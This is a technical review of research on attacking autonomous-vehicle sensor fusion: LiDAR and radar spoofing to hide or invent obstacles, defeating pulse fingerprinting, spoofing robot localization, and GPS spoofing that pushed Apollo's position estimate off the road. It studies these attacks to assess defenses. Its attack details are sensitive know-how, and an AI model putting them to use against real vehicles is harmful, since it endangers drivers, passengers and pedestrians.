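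A defense can also check behavior over time. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that defenses that check agreement at a single moment are weak against attacks that preserve it. It combines feature consistency with the motion of objects and each car's past record. A record is harder to fake than one map, but it gives attackers a new target. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) studies a defense that lowers a car's trust whenever the car fails to report an object it should be able to see. A local physical discrepancy that repeats from frame to frame then builds up into strong evidence against that car. If the car is honest, the attacker has removed a clean stream without having to outweigh it.

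### Gates that follow confidence

A gate can also set weights from each stream's final confidence. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) tested this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* on three tasks, each with two streams. One task was to predict the popularity of Reddit posts about climate from their text and from data about the author and community. Another was to judge the sentiment of video clips from the spoken words and from sound and images. They added noise to one stream and changed its scale, then compared three ways of combining the streams' probabilities.

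| Task and disrupted stream | Plain average, error | Confidence weights, error | Weights from data drift, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, none | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 |
| Reddit, text | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 |
| Reddit, author and community | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| Video, words | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Video, sound and images | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.322 |

Confidence weighting did no better than a plain average on any task. Shakhovska and colleagues say this is because disrupted streams remained confident in their wrong answers. The Reddit test provides good evidence for that. The intact stream alone had an error of 0.294 and the plain average had an error of 0.450, so in at least 15 percent of posts the disrupted text stream must have been both wrong and more confident than a correct intact stream.

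But the exact tie follows from arithmetic and would have occurred even if confidence had dropped in the disrupted streams. With two streams and two classes, a plain average already gives the more confident stream's answer. Weighting each stream by the probability of its top answer makes the more confident stream count for more, so it never changes which answer wins. The experiment therefore can't show whether confidence weights help or hurt.

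Weighting streams by confidence can make the fused result worse when there are three streams. Suppose two clean streams give the right answer a probability of 0.75 and a corrupted stream gives it 0.05. The plain average is 0.52, just high enough for the system to choose the right answer. Weighting the streams by their confidence (0.75, 0.75 and 0.95) lowers the average to 0.48, so the system chooses the wrong answer.

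The third method in the table lowers a stream's weight when its recent data differ from its validation data. This helped substantially when the other stream was good enough to rely on, but it raised the Reddit error without any disruption from 0.227 to 0.254. Shakhovska and colleagues tested the method only against crude disruption. Because it measures change across many inputs, an attacker who slightly alters a single input would barely affect the measurement.

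Learned gates can work well when a sensor fails in an obvious way. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) blanked out growing parts of a driving system's sensor data, and the system steadily shifted weight from the damaged sensor to the intact one. When about half of both sensors' data was missing, the system's error peaked near 1.3 m without attention weights but stayed near 0.3 m with them. Missing data are easy to recognize as unreliable, whereas the attacks on attention add features that the network treats as especially relevant.

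### Cameras and LiDAR on the same car

No published attack on camera–LiDAR fusion appears to explicitly raise the weight of one corrupted sensor, as SOMBRA does in its attack on cooperating cars. Recent attacks on camera–LiDAR systems use other methods.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, make camera and LiDAR data show the same false object. They insert an image patch and a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place in 400 recorded scenes, and deceive a fusion model 85.5 percent of the time. Because both streams are corrupted, the attacker does not need to change how the model weights them. However, the attacker must corrupt two sensors and align the results. Khan and Hasan simulated the effects of a projector and a signal injector without building either device.

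*Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs physical objects that deceive both camera and fusion detectors, using only the detectors' reported confidence as feedback. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, but can't tell whether a successful object also shifts weight from one sensor to the other, because the feedback covers only the final detections.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that divides a fixed perturbation budget between streams, in this case mostly language, sound and video. The attack estimates each stream's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the sensitivity of the model's error to them, and gives more of the budget to the more vulnerable streams. This does more damage than an even split. The error will often be sensitive to a stream with a high fusion weight, so the attack exploits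 the existing weights, but it isn't designed to raise them.

A direct test would record the sensors' weights before and after an attack, and compare the smallest successful change with and without a term that raises the corrupted sensor's weight. Some networks would need new instruments to record these weights. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned weights in current designs as "neither characterized nor auditable". It compares camera and LiDAR detections across 400,000 objects from three driving datasets, and finds that the balance between the sensors depends on the type of object, its distance and its direction. The camera alone detected 16.8 percent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Objects behind the car depended more on LiDAR than those in front.

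These gaps may matter more than the weights to an attacker who wants to hide an object. If only the camera detects a traffic cone, the attacker has no LiDAR detection to overcome, and hiding the cone from the camera may be nearly enough to hide it from the fused system.

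## Laboratory and road tests with laser and radar spoofing

In most of the experiments so far, researchers edited recorded data or messages between cars. An attacker at the roadside can't do that and must instead spoof the LiDAR by sending it laser pulses that it registers as echoes of its own. The false pulses compete with real echoes inside the sensor, before fusion, and many LiDARs keep the stronger signal.

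### The strongest echo wins

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo to calculate the distance to whatever reflected it. One pulse can produce several echoes because the beam widens as it travels, so part of it may hit a signpost while the rest reaches the wall behind. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) compared six commercial product lines. All six can record two echoes per pulse but keep only the strongest by default. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, reports the same setting in many self-driving vehicles. The default rests on the assumption that strong echoes come from nearby objects, which matter most for safety.

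This setting works like a fusion rule that gives the strongest echo a weight of 1 and every other echo a weight of 0. A false pulse has no effect unless it is stronger than the real echo, but even a slightly stronger one replaces that echo completely. The attacker therefore needs no extra signal power to make the false echo trusted at this stage, because the power that makes the measured distance wrong also makes the sensor select the false echo. The false point then enters the rest of the system as an ordinary measurement, with no record that the sensor discarded another echo.

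The attacker also has a physical advantage, because a laser aimed straight at the sensor loses far less light on the way than an echo does. A matte surface scatters laser light in all directions, so its echo weakens with the square of its distance, and a pedestrian at 20 m returns a quarter as much light as one at 10 m.

### Hiding obstacles

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used the strongest-echo rule to make obstacles disappear. Their false echoes seemed to come from just in front of the sensor. Real echoes from that close are often noise from rain or the car's own roof, so sensors and driving software delete points below a minimum distance, usually between 20 cm and 1 m. The false echo is brighter than the real one, so the sensor records it instead. The software then deletes it because it is too close, which leaves no points from the obstacle. In a test with a traffic cone, setting the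 LiDAR to record two echoes did not make the cone reappear.

Indoors, the attack reliably removed every point in a horizontal slice of 45 degrees. To find out how wide a slice an attacker needs, the researchers simulated the attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Erasing a pedestrian completely took 8 degrees, but detectors missed the pedestrian at much smaller angles. The average confidence of PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, fell below its threshold at 2 degrees. The LiDAR detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, reached that point at 3 degrees.

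They then ran three camera-LiDAR fusion models on the same data, leaving the camera images untouched. The table shows the percentage of pedestrians each model detected.

| Width of the attack | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73 | 80 | 63 |
| 1° | 50 | 66 | 56 |
| 2° | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| 3° | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| 4° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6° | 2 | 3 | 0 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much harder it is to fool a fused model than a LiDAR-only detector. By interpolation, the three fused models lost half of their detections at widths between 1.8 and 2.3 degrees, while the two LiDAR-only detectors failed at 2 and 3 degrees. The ratio of fused to LiDAR-only widths is therefore about 1 or lower. It could easily be off by a third because it compares different models and two definitions of failure, but there is no sign that a clean camera made the attack much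 harder.

The camera helped so little because of how these systems combine the streams. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera's detection to choose a region of space and then looks for LiDAR points inside it. Autoware, an open-source driving system, pairs a camera detection with a LiDAR detection only if their boxes overlap by at least half. In both designs, missing LiDAR points can block a detection even when the camera clearly shows a pedestrian. Some objects were also detected but counted as missed because their 3D boxes didn't overlap the true ones closely enough. When the researchers averaged over looser and stricter overlap requirements, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29 percent of vehicles after the attack had removed all their LiDAR points.

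Outdoors, the same team hid a pedestrian walking 4 m in front of a stationary LiDAR. With the LiDAR on a car driving toward a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90 percent of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent. The attack weakened in daylight and at longer range, removing fewer than 1,000 points at 10 m. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, attribute this limit to the earlier equipment's optics, since their own laser could inject more than 6,500 points at 10 m in daylight.

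CARLO, an existing defense, makes this attack slightly easier. It deletes detected objects if too many laser beams seem to pass through them, a sign that an attacker has drawn the object with a few false points. A half-erased pedestrian looks much the same, so CARLO deletes what is left. With CARLO running, hiding a pedestrian from PointPillars took 2.7 degrees on average instead of 3.3. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose another check, based on the horizontal angles of the points, which caught every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02 percent of normal cases.

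### From 60 points to 6,000

Creating a false object is harder than hiding a real one, because the false points have to resemble an object. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, could inject about 100 points, of which about 60 were stable. They added false points to recordings of real roads and ran Apollo's LiDAR software on the result, trying to make it detect an obstacle about 5 m ahead. Replaying their raw laser traces at 100 angles around the car never worked, and neither did 100 random patterns of 160 points each.

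They then used full knowledge of Apollo's network to search for a pattern that would work. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, put the success rate of this attack at about 75 percent. The attack used about 60 well-placed points, whereas 160 random points had failed.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that no longer required knowledge of the detector's network. The attack copied the point patterns of real cars that were far away or partly hidden behind other cars, and placed them close to the victim. Detectors learn to recognize such cars from few points, without checking whether anything is hiding the rest of the car. According to Capraru and colleagues, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time across three types of detector.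 It used up to 200 points, which became a standard assumption about how many points an attacker can spoof.

A real car directly ahead returns about 2,000 points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000, spread over more than 80 degrees, with errors of about 10 cm within a scan and 35 cm from one scan to the next. An attacker with this equipment can fake the whole car without having to exploit a weakness in the detector.

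The extra points raise the success rate only a little. In simulations without placement errors, thinning the false car to 100 points reduced success by only 3 percent on average. PointPillars models trained on two of the five datasets, Lyft and nuScenes, detected a car made of as few as 10 points. However, the test counted any detection that overlapped the false car at all, so it doesn't show whether the detectors became more confident as the number of points grew.

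More points may still help an attacker get past a defense. In *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), Xiao, Pan and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects with too few points for their distance. It removed at least 70 percent of forged cars in most tests, while the best earlier defense removed less than 30 percent. But the researchers assumed an attacker could add at most 200 points. A false car with 2,000 points could have the right density for its distance, leaving the network less to detect.

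### Points that agree with the camera

A camera could expose a false car in lidar data by showing an empty road. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this defense by adding up to 200 false lidar points without regard to the camera's view. Against three fusion models, the attack generally succeeded in less than 5 percent of cases. A fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

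The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car, behind or in front of it. A single camera measures direction well but can't measure distance directly, so its image of the real car fits the false points too. In one example, the fusion model placed the car at 20 false points 7 m behind it, even though the car had 238 real points.

A simulation of more than 75 million attacks covered three LiDAR-only detectors and four fusion models. When the real car was 15 to 40 m away, some combination of distance and number of points produced a false car in almost every case. The smallest number of points that worked was below 20 on average for nearly all the models. Fusion did not consistently raise this number. Attacks on one fusion model, Frustum PointNet, needed clearly more points at middle distances, but another, EPNET, was among the easiest to fool, along with two LiDAR-only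 detectors.

Fusion therefore made the attack harder mainly by restricting where the attacker can place false points. The attacker needs a real car in a suitable place, a line of sight to the victim's LiDAR, and a rough idea of where the victim's camera sees that car. These conditions are common in traffic because cars in the same lane tend to line up. The averages overstate the attacker's success, however, because the researchers tried many combinations for each car and kept the best, while an attacker on a road may get only one attempt. In a hardware test, the team used a laser to move a cluster of false points back and forth behind a parked car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with the laser and the target car both moving.

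This study and the one by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues both count detections, but neither reports the weight that a fusion model gave to the spoofed LiDAR. Some of the models have no explicit weight. In the others, a false detection could come from a higher LiDAR weight or from false points that fit the camera image.

### The smallest number of points that works

Capraru and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how many false points an attacker needs to make a detector more confident in a false car. They define the attack budget as the smallest number of false points that succeeds, and they report success at two confidence levels, above 10 percent and above 85 percent. They tested the PointPillars detector on simulated scenes, using an algorithm that searched for the most effective points.

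In clear weather the budget was 20 points at every distance from 10 to 24 m. Up to 20 m, those 20 points always produced a false car with more than 85 percent confidence. The budget was also 20 in almost every other condition, which suggests that 20 was a limit set for the search rather than the minimum needed. The table is therefore weak evidence that high confidence requires no more points than a bare detection, because it would not show whether 5 points were enough for 10 percent confidence.

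The comparison with real cars is more informative. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which the detector was more than 85 percent confident with a 16-beam LiDAR.

| Rain | False car, 10–15 m | Real car, 10–15 m | False car, 15–20 m | Real car, 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Light (5 mm/h) | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Medium (15 mm/h) | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
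| Heavy (30 mm/h) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

In rain, the detector was often more confident in a false car made of 20 points than in a real one with several times as many. The attacker chooses the points that most affect the network, while the rain limits which points a real car returns. A fusion rule that weights streams by confidence would then give the LiDAR more weight when it is spoofed than when it detects a real car. The samples are very small. All the percentages are multiples of 20, so each probably comes from only five positions.

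Rain can cut the attacker's budget to 2 points, but this is less alarming than it sounds. The budget dropped below 20 only beyond 20 m, in conditions where a real car could return fewer than 10 points. The attacker probably used fewer points because fewer were available. In heavy rain at that distance, 2 points got past the 10 percent threshold in a fifth of cases and never reached 85 percent. Rain also weakens the attacker's laser and shortens the attack's range.

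### Too bright to be a car

A LiDAR measures each point's brightness as well as its position, and the brightness can expose a false object. In a 2024 security conference poster, *Intensity-Aware Chosen Pattern Injection LiDAR Spoofing Attack*, Sako, Sato and colleagues point out that spoofed points often have the maximum brightness. On the Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most of these studies, brightness ranges from 0 to 255. Points on cars and people usually measure between 0 and 100, while spoofed points tend to reach 250 or more.

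The researchers changed the brightness of a car in recorded data and measured how confident a detector was that it was a car:

| Brightness of the car's points | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 (unaltered) | 0.48 |
| 75 | 0.42 |
| 255 | 0.17 |

This table comes from a single scan, but three detectors showed the same tendency on other recordings. Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence growing with the size of an input doesn't apply here, because brightness can't exceed 255. The poster also reports laser tests that lowered the brightness of injected points to between 60 and 75, where most of the detector's confidence would return.

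A stronger spoofed signal can make a false object more or less convincing, depending on the stage of processing. The sensor favors the brightest echo, but a detector that uses brightness is more likely to accept points that look like the cars in its training data. To create a false car, an attacker needs pulses that are brighter than the real echoes in the same directions but no brighter than those from a normal car. This is easy in front of open space, which returns little or no echo, and harder in front of a reflective wall.

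The VLP-16 corrects brightness for distance so that a car looks equally bright near and far. A false pulse of fixed strength will therefore look brighter if it is timed to appear farther away. The manufacturer does not publish the correction formula, but if it exactly followed the square of the distance, a false point at 40 m would appear 16 times as reflective as one at 10 m.

An attacker hiding an obstacle doesn't face this compromise, because the software deletes the false points before the detector sees them. The attacker can therefore make the points as bright as the laser allows. A system could catch this by checking brightness before it deletes nearby points, but it would then have to distinguish the attack from rain and reflections off the roof.

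Excessive brightness doesn't always stop an attack. Apollo's threshold for reporting an object was only 0.1 in the tests by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, so a score of 0.17 would pass on that scale. Detectors that ignore brightness don't have this protection at all. The simulations by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues change only the position of each point, so their success rates don't account for unnatural brightness.

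### Tests at driving speed

Until recently, no published test had used a target moving faster than 5 km/h or a range longer than 15 m. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tracked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 m away. Their attack hid an object from the car's detector with a success rate of at least 96 percent until the car was 20 m from the object, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed. They could also inject more than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h.

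In a further test, a real vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. This is much stronger evidence of danger than a drop in detection rates, because the error persisted through tracking and planning.

The speed of the car turned out to be less of an obstacle than the type of LiDAR. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tried to inject points into seven models, and only the VLP-16 let them choose a pattern. Five newer models had one of two features that manufacturers added to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other:

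- **Timing randomization** varies the interval between laser pulses. An attacker can't predict the next pulse, so a false echo appears at a random distance.
- **Pulse fingerprinting** sends two pulses for each measurement, with an interval that changes every time. The sensor rejects echoes that don't have the right interval.

In simulations based on these measurements, randomizing the LiDAR's timing cut the average success rate of false cars from at least 80 percent to between 16 and 34 percent for five detectors trained on KITTI. The training data made an even larger difference, so randomized timing alone doesn't show how well a car resists false objects. PointPillars detected a car in the scattered points in 10 percent of cases when trained on Apollo's data, in 90 percent when trained on Lyft, and in all cases when trained on nuScenes.

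Fingerprinting had the opposite pattern, reducing the success of hiding attacks by 63 percent but that of false objects by only 3 percent. In tests on the Hesai XT32, about 100 false points still got through by chance. That is enough to create a car, as the tests with thinned-out cars showed, but removing 100 random points from a real car leaves most of it in place.

### When a password competes with power

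That protection against hiding attacks did not last. Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues explain in *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting* that a false echo must match the fingerprint and be stronger than the real echo. Sending more false pulses raises the chance that two of them match by accident, but it also heats the laser and weakens each pulse. Because of this tradeoff, an ordinary attack removed at most 20 percent of the points on two fingerprinted LiDARs.

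An adaptive version of the attack concentrates on the part of the scene that contains the target. It removed 96 percent of points in that area on one of the LiDARs and 99 percent on the other. The fingerprint makes the attacker use more resources on each direction, so the attacker covers fewer directions. A narrow attack is enough to hide one pedestrian. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later tested the adaptive attack on a car at high speed, and it succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away.

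More complex fingerprints could restore the protection, but each additional pulse adds laser energy, and eye-safety rules limit the total. The LiDAR chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only two pulses and randomizes the ratio of their strengths as well as the interval between them. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so a real echo keeps its ratio. An attacker who sends a stream of equally strong pulses fails the check however bright they are.

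In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, no measurements survived the attack without the new check, while 73 percent survived with it. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterward; it did not yet run on the chip. They tested only the earlier, nonadaptive hiding attack, and say that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defense.

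Attackers can also use mirrors to create false objects, without a laser of their own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes road trials in which mirrors reflected the surroundings into a LiDAR and made objects appear where there were none. It reports that enlarging the mirrors from 0.18 to 0.6 square meters produced many more false points, packed more closely together, and that the largest arrangement resembled a real vehicle in size and shape. Because the light comes from the LiDAR itself, its timing and fingerprint should be correct, so checking the origin of the pulse would not help.

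### What power can do in radar

Radar also measures distance from the delay of an echo, but uses radio waves. Its real echoes are extremely weak, because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The echo's power therefore falls with the fourth power of distance, while a transmitter aimed at the radar loses power only with the square. A transmitter at the same distance as a real object, R, can match that object's echo by sending toward the radar a fraction of the radar's own power equal to

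σ / (4πR²)

where σ is the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to radar. For a car with a cross-section of 10 square meters at 50 m, the fraction is about 0.03 percent. Raw power is therefore unlikely to be what limits an attacker, who also has to imitate the radar's changing signal.

More power can lift a false echo above a radar's detection threshold. In radars that set this threshold from the average signal nearby, it can also raise the threshold enough to hide a weaker real object next to the false echo. But excessive power looks suspicious, as it does in LiDAR. If an echo's strength stays fixed while its apparent distance doubles, the implied cross-section becomes 16 times as large, so a tracker could notice that a supposed car at 100 m has the radar cross-section of a ship. These signal calculations don't show how a tracker's confidence changes with power.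 Zhou and colleagues' camera-radar experiments also don't show this, because they varied the number of false radar points rather than their power.

### Misleading a car about its own position

Self-driving cars and robots also use LiDAR to locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier ones. Many combine the result with data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't respond to laser light. Engineers generally consider this combination robust, and earlier spoofing attacks on it worked mainly in places with few distinctive features.

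In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected a false wall or corner that moved toward and away from the vehicle. In a real-world test in a feature-rich environment, their attack disrupted FAST-LIO2, which fuses LiDAR and inertial data, while two earlier attacks had no effect. The moving wall pulls the position estimate in a consistent direction, whereas the false points in earlier attacks pulled it in several directions and partly canceled out.

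The attacker must also limit how fast the false wall moves, because matching software ignores points that have moved too far since the last scan. The wall is most effective when it moves as fast as the software will still accept. The study measures the resulting position errors, but not how much weight the fused estimate gave to LiDAR.

Nagata and colleagues' defense compares the direction and speed of travel from LiDAR with those from the inertial sensors. If they differ too much, the system drops the LiDAR estimate and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. The defense detected errors caused by spoofing with more than 90 percent accuracy. It drops the LiDAR estimate because a laser can corrupt LiDAR but not the inertial sensors. But inertial estimates drift as small errors accumulate, so they can replace LiDAR only for a limited time.

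## Satellite navigation: spoofing tests and recorded incidents

Vehicles that travel long distances usually use satellite navigation, such as GPS, to correct the drift of their inertial sensors. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them at higher power. Researchers have published recordings of such attacks, and thousands of airline flights have encountered them since 2023.

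### Why a false position can look precise

A receiver measures the signal-to-noise ratio of each satellite's signal. Engineers give this ratio in decibels, a scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power and 3 dB means about twice the power. A higher ratio lets the receiver time the signal more precisely. The receiver also passes on an estimate of its position error, which in simple form is

stated error = error of each measured distance × geometry factor

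The geometry factor is small when the satellites are spread widely across the sky. If each distance is good to 1.5 m and the factor is 1.2, the stated error is 1.8 m. This formula does not compare the result with the true position.

Many receivers also check whether the measured distances to the satellites agree. Four satellites are enough to calculate three coordinates and the time, so the distances to any further satellites have to fit the same answer. This check exposes a single faulty satellite, but an attacker who imitates all the satellites can make every distance fit the same false position. That position may be 100 km off with a stated error of 2 m, and a fusion rule that uses inverse-variance weights will give it a large weight.

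The attacker can also influence the signal-to-noise ratio. Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues found in *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery* that their transmitter's signals could look unnaturally clean because they contained much less noise than signals from a real antenna. The transmitter could add noise to bring the ratio down to a normal level. An unusually high ratio may therefore expose a careless attacker, but a normal ratio is poor evidence that a signal is real.

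### Matched power and overwhelming power

The TEXBAT test battery is a set of six recordings from 2012, each about seven minutes long. In five of them, an attacker mixes false signals with real ones to try to shift the receiver's position by 600 m or its clock by the equivalent, 2 microseconds. The table shows three tests with a stationary receiver. The power advantage is the total power of the false signals relative to that of the real ones.

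| Target of the attack | Power advantage | False power / real power | Rise in total received power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 10 dB | 10 | 8 dB |
| Clock | 1.3 dB | 1.35 | 2.3 dB |
| Position | 0.4 dB | 1.10 | Less than 2 dB |

These figures fit a simple formula. If real signals make up a share s of the power the receiver normally picks up, and the false signals are a times as strong as the real ones, total power rises by a factor of 1 + s × a. With s = 0.52, the formula gives increases of 7.9, 2.3 and 2.0 dB. Even false signals only as strong as the real ones would raise total power by about 1.8 dB, so an attacker who leaves the real signals in place can't avoid some increase.

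False signals 10 dB stronger than the real ones easily took over the receiver. The receiver automatically turned down its amplification in response to the strong signals, which pushed the real ones down into the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio of the tracked signal rose significantly, so the false signal looked better than the real one had. But total received power rose sixfold, which a simple power monitor would detect.

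When the false signals were 1.3 dB stronger than the real ones, the two alternately reinforced and canceled each other, and the signal-to-noise ratio swung by 10 dB. The attack still shifted the clock by the intended amount, but the calculated position made large jumps during the takeover. With a 0.4 dB advantage, the receiver apparently kept following the real signal from at least one satellite while following false signals for the others. Humphreys and colleagues call a low power advantage "perilous" for the attacker.

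The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of power, because in the two weaker attacks the transmitter was also meant to keep the false radio waves in step with the real ones. This makes the attack harder to notice but also makes it harder to pull the receiver away from the real signal. There were no tests between 1.3 and 10 dB, so the power needed for a smooth takeover is unknown.

At the receiver, getting a false position trusted takes about as much effort as capturing the receiver, because a captured receiver reports the false position as its own measurement. The same is true of a LiDAR that keeps the strongest echo. Extra power mainly makes the takeover smoother and improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

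A defense can use this tradeoff by checking both total power and distortion from overlapping signals. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, but Wesson, Evans and Humphreys (2013) found that a receiver can reliably tell them from effective spoofing if the attacker's power advantage is strictly limited, and the power check imposes that limit. Telling them apart is harder for a moving receiver, because the real signals reaching it fade and reflect in changing ways. Both checks fail if an attacker with access to the antenna cable replaces the real signals with false ones of the same total power, because the real and false signals never overlap.

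The attacks in later recordings are harder to detect. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Texas Spoofing Test Battery (TEXBAT)* page describes two power-matched attacks from 2015 in which the false waves are aligned with the real ones. Humphreys and colleagues had considered such alignment practically impossible outside a laboratory, because it requires knowing the receiver's relative position to within centimeters.

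### When a driving system relies on GPS

To locate the car, Apollo combines GPS with inertial sensors and a LiDAR that matches its scans to a detailed map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, attacked this combination with false GPS positions alone. Apollo uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x of the car's position and a variance P for that estimate. When GPS reports a position z with a stated variance R, the filter (in one dimension) moves its estimate by

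K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

The filter predicts a position x with variance P and receives a GPS position z with variance R. It moves its estimate from x toward z by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the gap, where K is the weight given to GPS. Before applying this weight, the filter checks for outliers. A common rule rejects z if (z − x)²/(P + R) is above 3.84, which means the gap is more than 1.96 times the combined standard deviation. One false position can therefore shift the estimate by at most 1.96 × P/√(P + R).

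The next table applies this formula to three invented cases, with P and R given as standard deviations.

| Filter's uncertainty | Stated GPS error | Weight of GPS | Largest gap accepted | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 0.50 | 14 cm | 7 cm |
| 5 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.99 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm | 5 cm | 0.94 | 40 cm | 38 cm |

Cutting the stated GPS error to a tenth nearly doubles the weight of GPS but also makes the outlier check stricter, so the largest shift an attacker can cause grows by only about 40 percent. When the filter's own uncertainty is four times as high, the largest shift is more than five times as large. An attacker therefore gains much more by acting when the filter's uncertainty is high than by understating the GPS error.

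Shen and colleagues first searched for the most damaging false positions over ten-second periods. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, the best attack moved the position estimate by only 7.6 cm, because the LiDAR supplied five corrections between consecutive GPS positions. In a recording of a real drive, an attack could cause an error of more than 2 m in 14 percent of the periods.

In those periods, the error grew exponentially. After a few false positions, the filter's estimate was so far from the LiDAR's correct position that the outlier check rejected the LiDAR instead of the false stream. The takeovers were most strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter at the start of the attack and high uncertainty in the LiDAR's position during it.

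An attacker outside the car can't see these uncertainties. In the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, the attacker therefore starts with a small constant error and watches how the car responds. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker increases the error rapidly. On six recordings of real drives, with up to two minutes for each attack, FusionRipper moved the estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97 percent of cases and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 percent. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. On Apollo's own recording, neither stage used alone succeeded in more than about 14 percent of cases.

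These rates use the attack settings that worked best on each recording. With settings chosen from other recordings, the average success rate fell to 84.2 percent for leaving the road and 80.7 percent for entering the opposite lane, which is a fairer guide to what an attacker could expect. The team didn't attack a real car, but in a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the simulated car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another.

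FusionRipper worked without false reports of accuracy. Shen and colleagues gave every spoofed position the median uncertainty of real GPS data, and adding realistic random variation to the uncertainty and the position reduced the success rate by less than one percentage point. For five recordings without a suitable map, they gave the filter perfectly accurate LiDAR positions, also with a normal stated uncertainty, and the attack still worked. The attacker's main extra burden in getting the filter to accept the spoofed positions was waiting for a vulnerable moment, although Shen and colleagues didn't compare the errors needed with and without fusion.

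Shen and colleagues suggest checking the car's estimated position against lane markings detected by a camera, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) explores this defense further. But if the check only raises an alarm, the car still has no reliable position estimate and may have to stop in a traffic lane.

Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone's response to spoofing patterns like those seen around the world in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*. Some patterns made the drone crash, and a heading source that did not rely on satellites helped prevent crashes.

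### False positions in flight

Airliners are usually not the intended targets. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control organizations, explains that interference affects them mainly when they fly over or near conflict zones. According to OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Between July 15 and August 15 that year, it affected 41,000 flights.

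Much of the evidence comes from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their GPS position about twice a second, along with codes for the position's quality. One code gives an accuracy bound that should hold 95 percent of the time. Another gives a containment radius, which *Characterization of ADS-B Performance Under GNSS Interference* (Liu, Walter and colleagues, 2022) defines as the radius of a circle that contains the true position with a probability of 99.999 percent. *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* states that US rules require this radius to be less than 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 m) in normal operation.

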